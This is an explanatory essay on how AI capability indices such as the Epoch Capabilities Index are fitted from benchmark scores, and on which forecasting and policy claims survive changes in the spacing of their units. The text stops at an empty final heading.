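# Treating the units of AI capability indices as equal steps in forecasts and policy

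## What do the numbers on an AI capability index stand for?

An AI capability index, or composite index, gives each AI model a single score computed from its results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or science questions. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

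Forecasters, companies and governments use AI capability index scores to calculate rates of progress, extrapolate trends, or set thresholds at which rules start to apply. Much of this depends on every point representing the same amount of capability, so that a rise from 130 to 135 is as large a gain as a rise from 169 to 174. Telling which uses need that assumption requires some knowledge of how the scores are calculated.

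### Why one benchmark is not enough

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only while it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Outside that range, models of very different ability can all score 0% or close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was substantially better. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right. Models improve fast, so a benchmark does not stay useful for long. Epoch AI finds that scores tend to approach the maximum within one to three years.

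Tracking a longer trend therefore requires combining several benchmarks. Developers do not run every model on every test, and 60% on one benchmark may be more impressive than 90% on another, so a plain average of the available percentages would favour models that took easy tests. Epoch AI compares its solution to chess ratings, which can rate players and puzzles on the same scale. It assigns a capability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark, and the difference between the two determines the expected result.

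### From test results to one number

The relation between the two is a single formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α also belongs to the benchmark and sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, C − D is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the formula predicts a score of 50%.

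Statisticians call a curve used this way a link function, and the modeller chooses it. Ho and colleagues chose the simplest they could find. They assumed that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability when a benchmark is suitably difficult, and levels off smoothly towards 0% and 100%. The general approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different exams.

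Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so the formula gives it an expected score of σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.368), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.966), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 points for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks therefore separate models of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range.

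In practice, modellers work backwards from scores to capability. Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the observed score. A model that got 72% on ARC-AGI would have a capability of about 150. If the same model got 70% on WeirdML, that score alone would give 156. No single value of C fits both scores, so the modeller has to choose a compromise. Minimising the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores gives about 151. This is much nearer to the ARC-AGI figure because, on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI, a small error in capability produces a large error in the predicted score.

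The difficulties and slopes aren't known beforehand either. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and used a standard least-squares program to estimate all 255 unknowns together (a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark). The method works only where the tests overlap. If one model was tested on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and another model on the intermediate one and a new one, the shared benchmark links the two models, and also links the old benchmark to the new one.

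The collection has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page. Before fitting, Epoch adjusts the raw percentages. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch rescales the scores to make 25% count as zero, and a raw 70% becomes 60%. If a benchmark contains faulty questions, Epoch rescales the scores so that the best attainable result counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its main tiers. When a model was run under several settings, Epoch includes only its best result on each benchmark in the fit.

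"Capability" here means the position on the scale that best accounts for a model's results on this collection of tests. The formula fits decently, explaining on average 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but it doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model's position also depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are divided. Splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

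### Anchors, refitting and the Bayesian revision

The formula doesn't fix where zero lies or how large a point is, so the modeller has to set both by convention. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any difference C − D. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing every slope by ten doesn't change the product α(C − D). The predicted scores are identical in each case, so no benchmark result could favour one version over another.

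Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI anchored its public index to two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's two scores describe the same capability on different scales, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature. Epoch AI says that the absolute values are "meaningless by themselves" and that it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

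Scores also change because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, so adding a new one can shift the score of an old model whose own results are unchanged. Part of this movement is hidden because the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep their scores by definition. If new data increased the underlying distance between them by 5% and left the distances above GPT-5 unchanged, Claude Fable 5.2, now 24 points above GPT-5, would fall from 174 to about 173. Scores from different editions of the index are therefore not strictly in the same unit, though the discrepancies seem to be small so far.

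In November 2026 two Epoch researchers, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, replaced the older fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a probability distribution over each model's possible capabilities. Epoch publishes the mean of that distribution as the model's score, along with an interval that holds 90% of the probability. The new procedure also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The two anchors have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition at 130 and 150, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

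The revision made it possible to compare models directly. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average.

The Bayesian version also keeps the logistic curve, so the new intervals describe uncertainty about a model's place on the scale if the curve is right, and leave out any doubt about the curve itself. This version cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch moves them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the results depend on this choice, probably because small differences in scores near 100% imply large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds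 to a capability about 33 points above the difficulty, and a score of 99.99% to one about 44 points above it.

### Kinds of scale

How much this matters depends on what claims one wants to make with the numbers. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by the claims their numbers can support. Temperature illustrates the three types that matter here.

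Someone who ranks five rooms by feel, from coldest to warmest, has an ordinal scale, on which only the order carries information. They could number the rooms 1 to 5, or 1, 2, 3, 10 and 400. Any monotone rescaling, meaning any change of numbers that keeps their order, is allowed.

Celsius is an interval scale. Equal differences in the reading stand for equal differences in temperature, but the zero and the size of the degree are conventions. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F, and the two steps are equal to each other on either scale. The only rescalings allowed are affine ones, which multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant.

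The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning in kelvins that it lacks in degrees Celsius. Gross, in *Measurement*, asks whether a day at 20 °C is twenty times as warm as one at 1 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 33.8, a factor of about two. In kelvins, the warmer day is about 7% above the colder.

Measurement theorists call a claim meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every rescaling that its type of scale allows. "Tuesday was warmer than Monday" is meaningful on ordinal, interval and ratio scales. "It warmed as much on Tuesday as on Wednesday" is meaningful on interval and ratio scales but not on an ordinal one. "Tuesday was twice as warm as Monday" is meaningful only on a ratio scale.

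The test can be run on the capabilities that Ho and colleagues published for four models. In the table below, the second column holds their values. The third moves them to anchors of 130 and 150 by an affine rescaling. The fourth replaces each value C by e^C, which keeps the order and changes the spacing. (Epoch's current figures for GPT-4 and o1-mini come from later fits and need not agree with the third column.)

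| Model | Ho and colleagues | Anchored at 130 and 150 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 4.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 | 6.11 |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 138.3 | 8.67 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150.0 | 14.15 |

GPT-5 scores 66% higher than GPT-4 in the second column but 20% higher in the third, only because the zero has moved. Percentages of an index score are therefore meaningless, and a careful user avoids them. Ho and colleagues instead compare differences when they claim that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. In both columns, o1-mini has covered 53% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the ratio of two differences doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit.

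In the fourth column, o1-mini has covered only 40% of the distance. The models are in the same order as before, and every prediction about benchmark results stays the same if we rewrite the formula to match. With c = e^C and d = e^D, the expected score is c^α/(c^α + d^α), which equals σ(α(C − D)). So the benchmark results are equally compatible with 53% and 40%. This second kind of arbitrariness, in the spacing between the scores, does affect what people conclude from an index.

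Given the logistic formula, the ECI is an interval scale, because the fit fixes everything except the zero and the unit. If more capable models only need to have higher numbers, the fourth column is as good as the third and the scale is ordinal. *Basic Measurement Theory* treats the type of a scale as a mathematical question with a definite answer, independent of the experimenter's wishes. The answer still depends on which relations among the models the numbers have to represent, and views on AI indices differ on that point.

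Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disagrees. It compares the ECI to IQ, whose intervals also come from modelling assumptions, and argues that the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Psychologists have long had similar trouble with test scores. A 1959 version of Stevens's classification, tabulated in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores (distances from the average, in units of the typical spread) as interval with a question mark. It is debatable whether equal units are better justified under the logistic curve than under its rivals.

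### Other vertical axes

The ECI is one of several quantities that people plot against time to show AI progress, and each comes with its own spacing.

The simplest index is an average of percentage scores over a fixed set of benchmarks. It needs no statistical model, but it understates differences between AI models near the top and the bottom of the scale. On WeirdML and ARC-AGI, with the slopes above, a rise in the ECI from 145 to 150 raises the average expected score by 17 percentage points, while a rise from 165 to 170 raises it by 3.

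Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. Some researchers instead report its exponential, perplexity. Log-perplexities of 3, 2 and 1 are evenly spaced, but the corresponding perplexities, about 20, 7.4 and 2.7, are not.

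A model's time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure has a natural zero and a familiar unit, so one horizon can meaningfully be twice as long as another, though this may not mean twice the capability. Ho and colleagues compared time horizons with their own capability numbers and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with capability, which accounted for 85% of the variation. By their formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about four and a half points with the anchors in the table. Epoch's rule of thumb when it launched the index was five points. (METR's results have since become one of the ECI's inputs, so the two measures are no longer independent.) If the horizon doubles every five points,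 a model that gains ten points on the ECI goes from one hour to four, or from 40 hours to 160.

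## Which statements about an index survive a change in the spacing of its scores?

An index can still be useful to someone who doubts that its points are equal steps, because some statements about its scores stay true under every monotone rescaling. A little calculus is enough to distinguish these from statements that some rescalings make false.

The score at time t is x(t), for example the best score any model had reached by then. An increasing function g replaces each score with a new number, so that higher scores still get higher numbers. The respaced trend is g(x(t)). If the graph of g is a straight line, the rescaling is affine and only the zero and the unit change. If the graph is curved, one old point equals more new units in some parts of the scale than in others. The number of new units per old point at score x is the slope of g there, written g′(x).

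Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Going from 40 to 50 km/h adds as much speed as going from 60 to 70 km/h, but over a 100 km trip the first increase saves 30 minutes and the second saves only about 14. Speed and travel time put the four journeys in the same order from slowest to fastest, but space them differently.

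### Order, dates and averages

Respacing an index's scores with an increasing function doesn't change their order. A model that scores above another still scores higher after the change, and a record score is still a record. Epoch AI's 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 also stays the same, because it depends only on how often one model ranks above the other across the plausible values of their scores.

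The date when a developer first reached a given level also survives respacing. If a developer first matched GPT-5's score in March, that remains true after respacing, even though the number for GPT-5's level changes. A future date read off an extended trend line may be different, because it also depends on the shape of the line, which respacing can change.

All this assumes that only the finished scores are rescaled. Adding benchmarks to an index or weighting them differently can change the order of the models.

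Averages are less robust. Suppose developer A has three models that score 120, 132 and 156, and developer B has three that score 130, 135 and 137. A's average is higher, at 136 against 134. If the top of the scale is compressed so that 156 becomes 140 and the other scores stay the same, the six models keep their order, but A's average drops to about 131 and B leads. Stevens pointed out that the item at the median stays there under any order-preserving change, whereas an item at the mean is sure to stay there only under a linear one. The medians here are 132 and 135, so B has the higher median under any spacing that preserves the order.

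Epoch AI's published ECI scores are the means of each model's probability distribution. Respacing a mean does not give the same number as respacing the values in the distribution and then averaging them. If Epoch AI published medians instead, both methods would give the same number.

Some differences between averages nevertheless keep the same sign however the scores are spaced. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a study of survey answers on ordered scales, gives a condition for this. It concerns how a factor such as income changes the share of people who answer above each boundary between neighbouring answers. If the estimated effect has the same sign at every boundary, no respacing of the answers can reverse the factor's effect on the average. For the two developers, the corresponding condition is that A has at least as many models as B above every possible cut-off. With scores of 131,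 136 and 156 against B's 130, 135 and 137, A would meet this condition and have the higher average on every spacing.

### Who gained more?

A comparison of two gains usually depends on the spacing. If A rises from 140 to 150 and B from 130 to 138, A gains ten points and B gains eight. Stretching the scale enough between 130 and 138 would make B's gain larger.

The exception is when A starts below B and finishes above it, in which case A has gained more however the scores are spaced. Suppose A went from 125 to 145 and B from 130 to 140. A's gain then includes all of B's, plus the stretches from 125 to 130 and from 140 to 145.

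Psychologists have the same problem with interactions, which are differences between two differences. They look for an interaction by checking whether two lines on a graph are parallel. Wagenmakers and colleagues recount how Geoffrey Loftus showed in 1978 that an order-preserving rescaling can always remove an interaction unless the lines cross. They reviewed citations, textbooks and a year of articles in one journal, questioned students and faculty, and found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of this 33 years later. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, repeat the warning and apply it to yes-or-no outcomes and to scales with a floor and a ceiling, which benchmark percentages also have.

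### How respacing changes speed and acceleration

The speed of the respaced trend follows from the chain rule:

(g(x))′ = g′(x) x′

The new speed is the old speed multiplied by g′(x), the worth of a point at the current score. Because g′(x) is positive, the trend keeps its direction, but the size of its slope changes.

Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes. Both factors in g′(x) x′ can vary over time. The old speed x′ changes at the rate x″. The worth of a point changes because the score is moving along the scale, and it does so at the rate g″(x) x′. The product rule combines the two:

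(g(x))″ = g″(x)(x′)² + g′(x)x″

The term g′(x)x″ is the old acceleration converted into new units, and it always has the same sign as x″. The term g″(x)(x′)² comes from the rescaling. It is positive where each old point converts to more new units as the score rises, and negative where each converts to fewer. If this second term has the opposite sign to x″ and is larger in magnitude than the first term, an acceleration on the old scale becomes a slowdown on the new one, or the reverse.

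The formula is easier to interpret in percentages. Dividing it by the new speed, g′(x)x′, gives

growth rate of new speed = growth rate of old speed + growth rate of a point's worth

Suppose an index is climbing at 10 points a year, and this pace is growing at a rate of 20% a year. If respacing the scores makes the worth of a point fall at a rate of 2% per point, then at 10 points a year it falls at a rate of 20% a year. The two rates cancel, so the respaced trend has no acceleration at that moment.

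For an affine rescaling, g″ is zero and the extra term vanishes, so acceleration keeps its sign and the ratio between two speeds doesn't change. Claims about either therefore need an interval scale. Ballou (2009) points out in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that the usual methods of judging teachers by their pupils' gains need one too.

Time horizons and ECI scores show the effect on two scales that people use. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Suppose a score of 130 corresponds to a horizon of one hour, and the best score rises from 130 to 145 in one year and to 155 in the next. The horizon then rises from one hour to eight in the first year and to 32 in the second. The yearly gain falls by a third in ECI points, from 15 to 10, but more than triples in hours, from 7 to 24.

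### Any rising trend can take any rising shape

Any steadily rising trend can be made straight, convex (bending upwards) or concave (flattening out) by the choice of g. One choice that makes it straight is T(s), the date on which the trend reached score s. T qualifies as a rescaling because a steadily rising trend reaches each score only once, and higher scores later, so T is an increasing function. Plotting T against time instead of the score gives a straight line, because T(x(t)) = t.

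Applying another increasing function h gives the trend other shapes, because h(T(x(t))) = h(t). With h(t) = e^t the trend curves upwards, and with h(t) = −e^(−t) it keeps rising but flattens out.

American schools have long reported test results on a similar scale, the grade-equivalent scale, on which the median pupil gains one unit a year by definition. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) contrasts it with scales from item response theory, the approach behind the ECI. On those scales, pupils' growth generally slows in the higher grades.

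Schulz and Nicewander illustrate the difference with the heights of 160 boys, measured from their third to eighteenth birthdays. Average height rose by 7.4 cm between the ages of 13 and 14 but by only 1.0 cm between 17 and 18. They then converted each height into an "age equivalent", roughly the age at which that height is typical. On this scale, the median boy grew by about one unit every year.

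Between the ages of 14 and 18, the standard deviation of the boys' heights fell from 7.9 to 6.5 centimetres but rose from 1.8 to 3.9 age equivalents. Whether the boys became more alike therefore depends on the scale. A claim that AI developers are converging or drifting apart in capability has the same weakness if it is based on the spread of their scores.

Most people would trust the centimetres here because anyone can check that one centimetre is as long as another by laying them side by side. Nobody can compare two ECI points this way, so a preference for one spacing of the index needs other support.

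The one limit on this freedom is that the same g has to apply to every model, so an analyst who picks a rescaling to straighten one developer's trend also determines the shape of every other developer's trend.

### An example with three scores

The invented index below has a score of 100 at the start, 110 after one year and 130 after two. The other two columns change the spacing of these scores but keep their order.

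| | Index | Respacing 1 | Respacing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After one year | 110 | 1 | 2 |
| After two years | 130 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain in first year | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain in second year | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Second gain divided by first | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The pace doubled on the original index, was constant with the scores respaced as 0, 1 and 2, and halved with them respaced as 0, 2 and 3. The three scores alone give no reason to prefer one spacing to another.

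The columns make different assumptions about what a point is worth. In respacing 1, the ten points from 100 to 110 are worth one new unit, and so are the twenty points from 110 to 130, which makes each later point worth half as much as an earlier one. In respacing 2, the ten early points are worth two units and the twenty later ones are worth one, which makes each later point worth a quarter as much as an earlier one. Anyone who finds even the smaller decline implausible has a reason to believe in the speed-up.

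### The break-even unit ratio

The same reasoning gives a general test for any reported speed-up. Suppose an index rose by a points a year in an earlier period and by b points a year in a later one. The slope ratio is r = b/a. Let u₁ be the average worth of a point over the range of scores that the trend covered in the earlier period, and u₂ the average over the range it covered in the later one. The respaced speeds are u₁a and u₂b, so

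respaced slope ratio = r × (u₂/u₁)

The speed-up vanishes when the right-hand side equals 1, which happens when u₂/u₁ = 1/r. This value is the break-even unit ratio.

For a reported doubling, r is 2 and the break-even unit ratio is 0.5. If later points are worth less than half as much as earlier ones, progress slowed. If they are worth 80% as much, progress still sped up, but by a factor of 1.6. If they are worth more than earlier points, the index understates the speed-up.

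A change in spacing can erase a small speed-up much more easily than a large one. A slope ratio of 1.2 has a break-even ratio of 0.83, so the speed-up disappears if later points are worth about 17% less than earlier ones. If the slope triples, later points would have to be worth two-thirds less. The same calculation works for published estimates of acceleration.

A gradual decline in the value of a point can be enough to make a speed-up vanish. In the invented index, the two yearly gains are equal if each point is worth about 4.7% less than the one below it. This decline compounds, so a point is worth only 62% as much as the point ten below it. The further apart the two ranges of scores are, the smaller the decline per point needed to cancel a given speed-up.

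*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on plots of benchmark scores, suggests that ratios can help to cancel out dubious units. This works if the unit is the same size throughout the scale. If the unit varies in size, it cancels only when both parts of the ratio come from the same place on the scale, which happens in two useful cases.

### Sharp breaks in a trend

A sudden change in a trend's slope survives every smooth rescaling, meaning one whose own slope doesn't jump. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 130, and by 20 points a year from then on. If g converts old scores to new ones, the new score rises at a rate of g′(130) × 10 immediately before the break and g′(130) × 20 immediately after it. The factor g′(130) cancels in the ratio, so the pace still doubles at that moment. A rescaling with a corner at exactly 130 could hide the break, but the size of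 a point on the new scale would then have to halve abruptly at the same score where the pace doubled.

With real data, an analyst can only measure average speeds over some period before and after the break, and the scores in those two periods are different. If each point is worth 4.7% less than the one below it, the respaced slope ratio is 1 when measured over a year on either side of the break, so the speed-up disappears. The ratio is 1.67 over three months on either side and 1.88 over one month.

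Shorter periods therefore bring the ratio closer to 2, but they also contain less evidence. In the month before the break, the score rises by only 0.8 points, so a one-point error in either reading would be larger than the rise itself, and the month may not contain a new record.

With only a few record scores a year, a sharp break and a gradual bend can fit the data about equally well. Only the sharp break is sure to survive a smooth rescaling of the scores, which can straighten a gradual bend completely. An analyst who fits two straight lines to a trend has assumed a sharp break, and a good fit doesn't by itself show that the change was sudden.

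### Two developers at the same score

The other case is a comparison of two developers' speeds at the same score. Suppose A was gaining 15 points a year when it reached 150, and B was gaining 10. Respacing multiplies both speeds by the same factor, g′(150), so A was 1.5 times as fast at that score on every smooth spacing. A single developer's rising trend passes each score only once, so its early and late speeds are measured at different scores, and respacing can multiply them by different factors. A claim that its progress accelerated therefore needs equal units.

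An analyst can also avoid instantaneous speeds by timing both developers over the same range of scores. If A took eight months to get from 140 to 150 and B took twelve, A was 1.5 times as fast over that range. This ratio holds however the scores are spaced, because both developers made the same gain.

Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, proposed this method for research on memory. Other psychologists had compared people who had learned a list of words well with others who had learned it less well. Both groups' scores fell by similar amounts over the same number of days, so the psychologists concluded that better learning doesn't slow forgetting. Loftus objected by comparing forgetting to radioactive decay. Two lumps of the same radioactive material, one of 20 units and one of 10, decay by the same law. In the first day the large lump loses 12.6 units and the small one 6.3, so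 the large one appears to decay faster. But after 0.69 days the large lump is down to 10 units, and from then on it decays exactly as the small one did from the start.

Loftus therefore asked how long each group took to fall from one given score to another. In a 1929 experiment, people who had practised a list for twice as many trials as they needed to learn it took 4.1 days to drop from 4.65 remembered items to 2.05, while people who had practised for one and a half times as many took 3.0 days. By this comparison, better learning did slow forgetting, and the conclusion holds for any measure of memory that puts the scores in the same order.

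A related result applies to speeds averaged over a range of scores. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when two effects have the same sign at every boundary, respacing the scores can move their ratio only between its smallest and largest values at any single boundary. By the same argument, if developer A was between 1.2 and 1.6 times as fast as developer B at every score from 140 to 150, the ratio of their average speeds over those scores lies between 1.2 and 1.6 on every smooth spacing, provided both averages use the same weights.

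The method has limits, some of which Loftus set out. The two trends must overlap and include enough measurements to show their shapes. Equal scores must also stand for equal states. Loftus doubted that this would hold if one group had memorised words through mental images and the other by repetition. Similarly, two AI models with the same ECI score can have different strengths, as the Claude and Gemini models do. The comparison also involves different dates. A developer that reaches 140 a year after its rival may have better chips and can read what others have published in the meantime, so a faster climb from there isn't proof of better research.

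### Which claims need which kind of scale

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark scores can support loose rankings and milestones, but are very unreliable evidence that progress is slowing, that models are more than halfway to superhuman coding, or that a projected score means something in particular. According to the essay, those last three claims would require scores to be proportional to what they measure.

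Of these claims, only "half as capable" requires a scale with a true zero. Equal intervals are enough to establish a slowdown, and for "halfway" if both ends are points on the scale, as in halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

*Basic Measurement Theory* makes the related point that whether an operation is permissible depends on the whole statement in which it appears, so the table below lists kinds of claim rather than operations such as averaging or dividing. "Equal intervals" means that a claim of that kind can fail if the intervals are unequal, though a particular case may still hold. For example, a reported doubling in the rate of progress is still a speed-up as long as later points represent more than half as much progress as earlier ones.

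| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or record | A's model is more capable than B's | Order |
| Date of a past milestone | B matched GPT-5 in March | Order |
| Lag in months | B reached A's score nine months after A did | Order |
| Comparison of medians | A's median model outranks B's | Order |
| Comparison of averages | A's models are better on average than B's | Equal intervals, unless A has at least as many models as B above every cut-off |
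| Comparison of gains | A improved more than B this year | Equal intervals, unless A started behind B and finished ahead |
| Spread | The leading developers are converging | Equal intervals |
| Speeds at the same score | A was improving 1.5 times as fast as B when each reached 150 | Order, if the rescaling is smooth |
| Sharp break | The pace doubled at the moment the score reached 130 | Order, if the rescaling is smooth and the data show that the break was sudden |
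| Acceleration or slowdown | Progress was twice as fast this year as last year | Equal intervals |
| Share of a distance | o1-mini is halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Equal intervals |
| Extrapolated date | The best score will reach 200 in two years | A trend that keeps its shape on the chosen spacing, which equal intervals don't guarantee |
| Percentage or multiple | A's model is 20% more capable than B's, or twice as capable | True zero |

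## What reasons are there for treating index units as equal?

Epoch AI intends the points of its index to be equal steps. It calls a ten-point rise equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It also holds that the slope of a trend means nothing in absolute terms, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Changing the spacing between scores can reverse a conclusion that progress has sped up or slowed down, so such a conclusion needs a good reason for the spacing used.

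People's impressions of AI models don't support treating the units as equal, at least in the one comparison Ho and colleagues report. In a fit that included older models, GPT-4 was about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 was about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, may explain the reaction, and that their own estimates for early models are especially unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but they only account for the mismatch, so these impressions still aren't evidence that the units are equal.

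### Equal steps in the odds

A better argument starts from the formula. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its odds of success are 80 to 20, or four to one. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D)

where the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Suppose every benchmark had a slope of 0.1. A gain of seven points would then double a model's odds on every benchmark, because e^(0.1 × 7) is about 2. It would take one model from 50% to 67% and another from 90% to 95%. Each point would have the same measurable effect for weak and strong models, on easy and hard tests. Chess ratings work this way: a 100-point lead implies the same odds between two beginners as between two grandmasters.

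Statisticians call the version with equal slopes the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) emphasises a property that Rasch called "specific objectivity". When the model holds, a comparison of two people doesn't depend on which questions they answered.

Even in this ideal case, someone has to choose log-odds as the measure. A model whose odds go from 1 to 2 to 4 has taken two equal steps in log-odds, but in plain odds the second step is twice as large as the first. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that some researchers regard statements about odds or log-odds as meaningful in themselves, while others hold that any increasing transformation of the ability scores gives an equally valid model.

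The ECI also departs from the ideal case because its benchmarks have different slopes, so the effect of a point depends on the benchmark. With the slopes given earlier, a five-point gain multiplies a model's odds by 1.5 on WeirdML and by 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Equal gains still have equal effects within each benchmark, so a second five-point gain multiplies the odds on WeirdML by 1.5 again. Points therefore remain equal, although the unequal slopes make them harder to interpret. The choice of a logistic curve is a more serious weakness.

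### Other curves fit about as well

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark, its successor scores 80% and the model after that scores 95%. The table shows the size of the two improvements under three link functions. The second function comes from the normal distribution, which psychologists have also used for this purpose. The third is a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

| Link function | Gain from 50% to 80% | Gain from 80% to 95% | Second gain divided by first |
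|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Clipped straight line | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the same three scores, progress speeds up slightly, slows down slightly or halves.

Benchmark results could in principle show which curve is right, but so far they haven't. When Ho and colleagues refitted their data with the clipped line, it explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The S-curve did slightly better on two other standard criteria, AIC and BIC. Ho and colleagues concluded that the two predicted scores left out of the fit similarly well.

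A defender of the index can argue that the table exaggerates the problem because it uses only one benchmark. A model near the top of one benchmark is usually near the middle of a harder one, where all three curves are almost straight, so combining many benchmarks should make the spacing less sensitive to the choice of curve. ECI scores also correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart that just numbered the models from worst to best would look much the same.

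A high correlation is weak evidence about spacing. For 17 well-known models whose capabilities Ho and colleagues list, the correlation between capability (C) and rank is 0.99. But C also has a correlation of 0.99 with both e^C and −e^(−C), two rescalings that keep the models in the same order but change the spacing. On the e^C scale, a small gain in C near GPT-5 counts for 2.9 times as much as the same gain near GPT-4. On the −e^(−C) scale, it counts for only about a third as much, a difference large enough to erase a reported doubling of the pace.

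### What remains without a common curve

The ECI formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. This assumption does more to fix the scale's spacing than the exact choice of curve does, because it lets overlapping benchmarks provide information about spacing. If only one region of the scale were stretched, the curves of the benchmarks in that region would change shape and no longer match the others.

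There is no strong reason to expect different benchmarks' curves to have the same shape. A benchmark score is the share of questions that a model gets right, so the curve depends on how many questions the benchmark has at each level of difficulty. A benchmark that combined a set of easy questions with a set of very hard ones would have a curve that rose, flattened out and then rose again. Test designers have no common rule for how many questions to write at each level.

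Mokken scaling, which the political scientist Robert Mokken introduced in 1971, lets the curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer differ in shape from question to question. It requires only that a higher ability never lowers that chance, as the review *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains. Some versions also require that the curves not cross, which puts the questions in a single order of difficulty too.

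Without a specified curve, the model no longer determines the spacing between ability levels. Replacing C with e^C meant giving up the logistic curve, but Mokken's requirement still holds after any increasing rescaling of ability. The rescaled model is then equivalent to the original, according to *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023).

Order alone is enough for some purposes, such as finding faulty questions in AI benchmarks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) does this with statistics in Mokken's tradition. For rates of progress, the size of an index point also matters. The points may be nearly equal if the curves have nearly the same shape, but the more the shapes differ, the more the size of a point can vary.

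### Getting intervals from order

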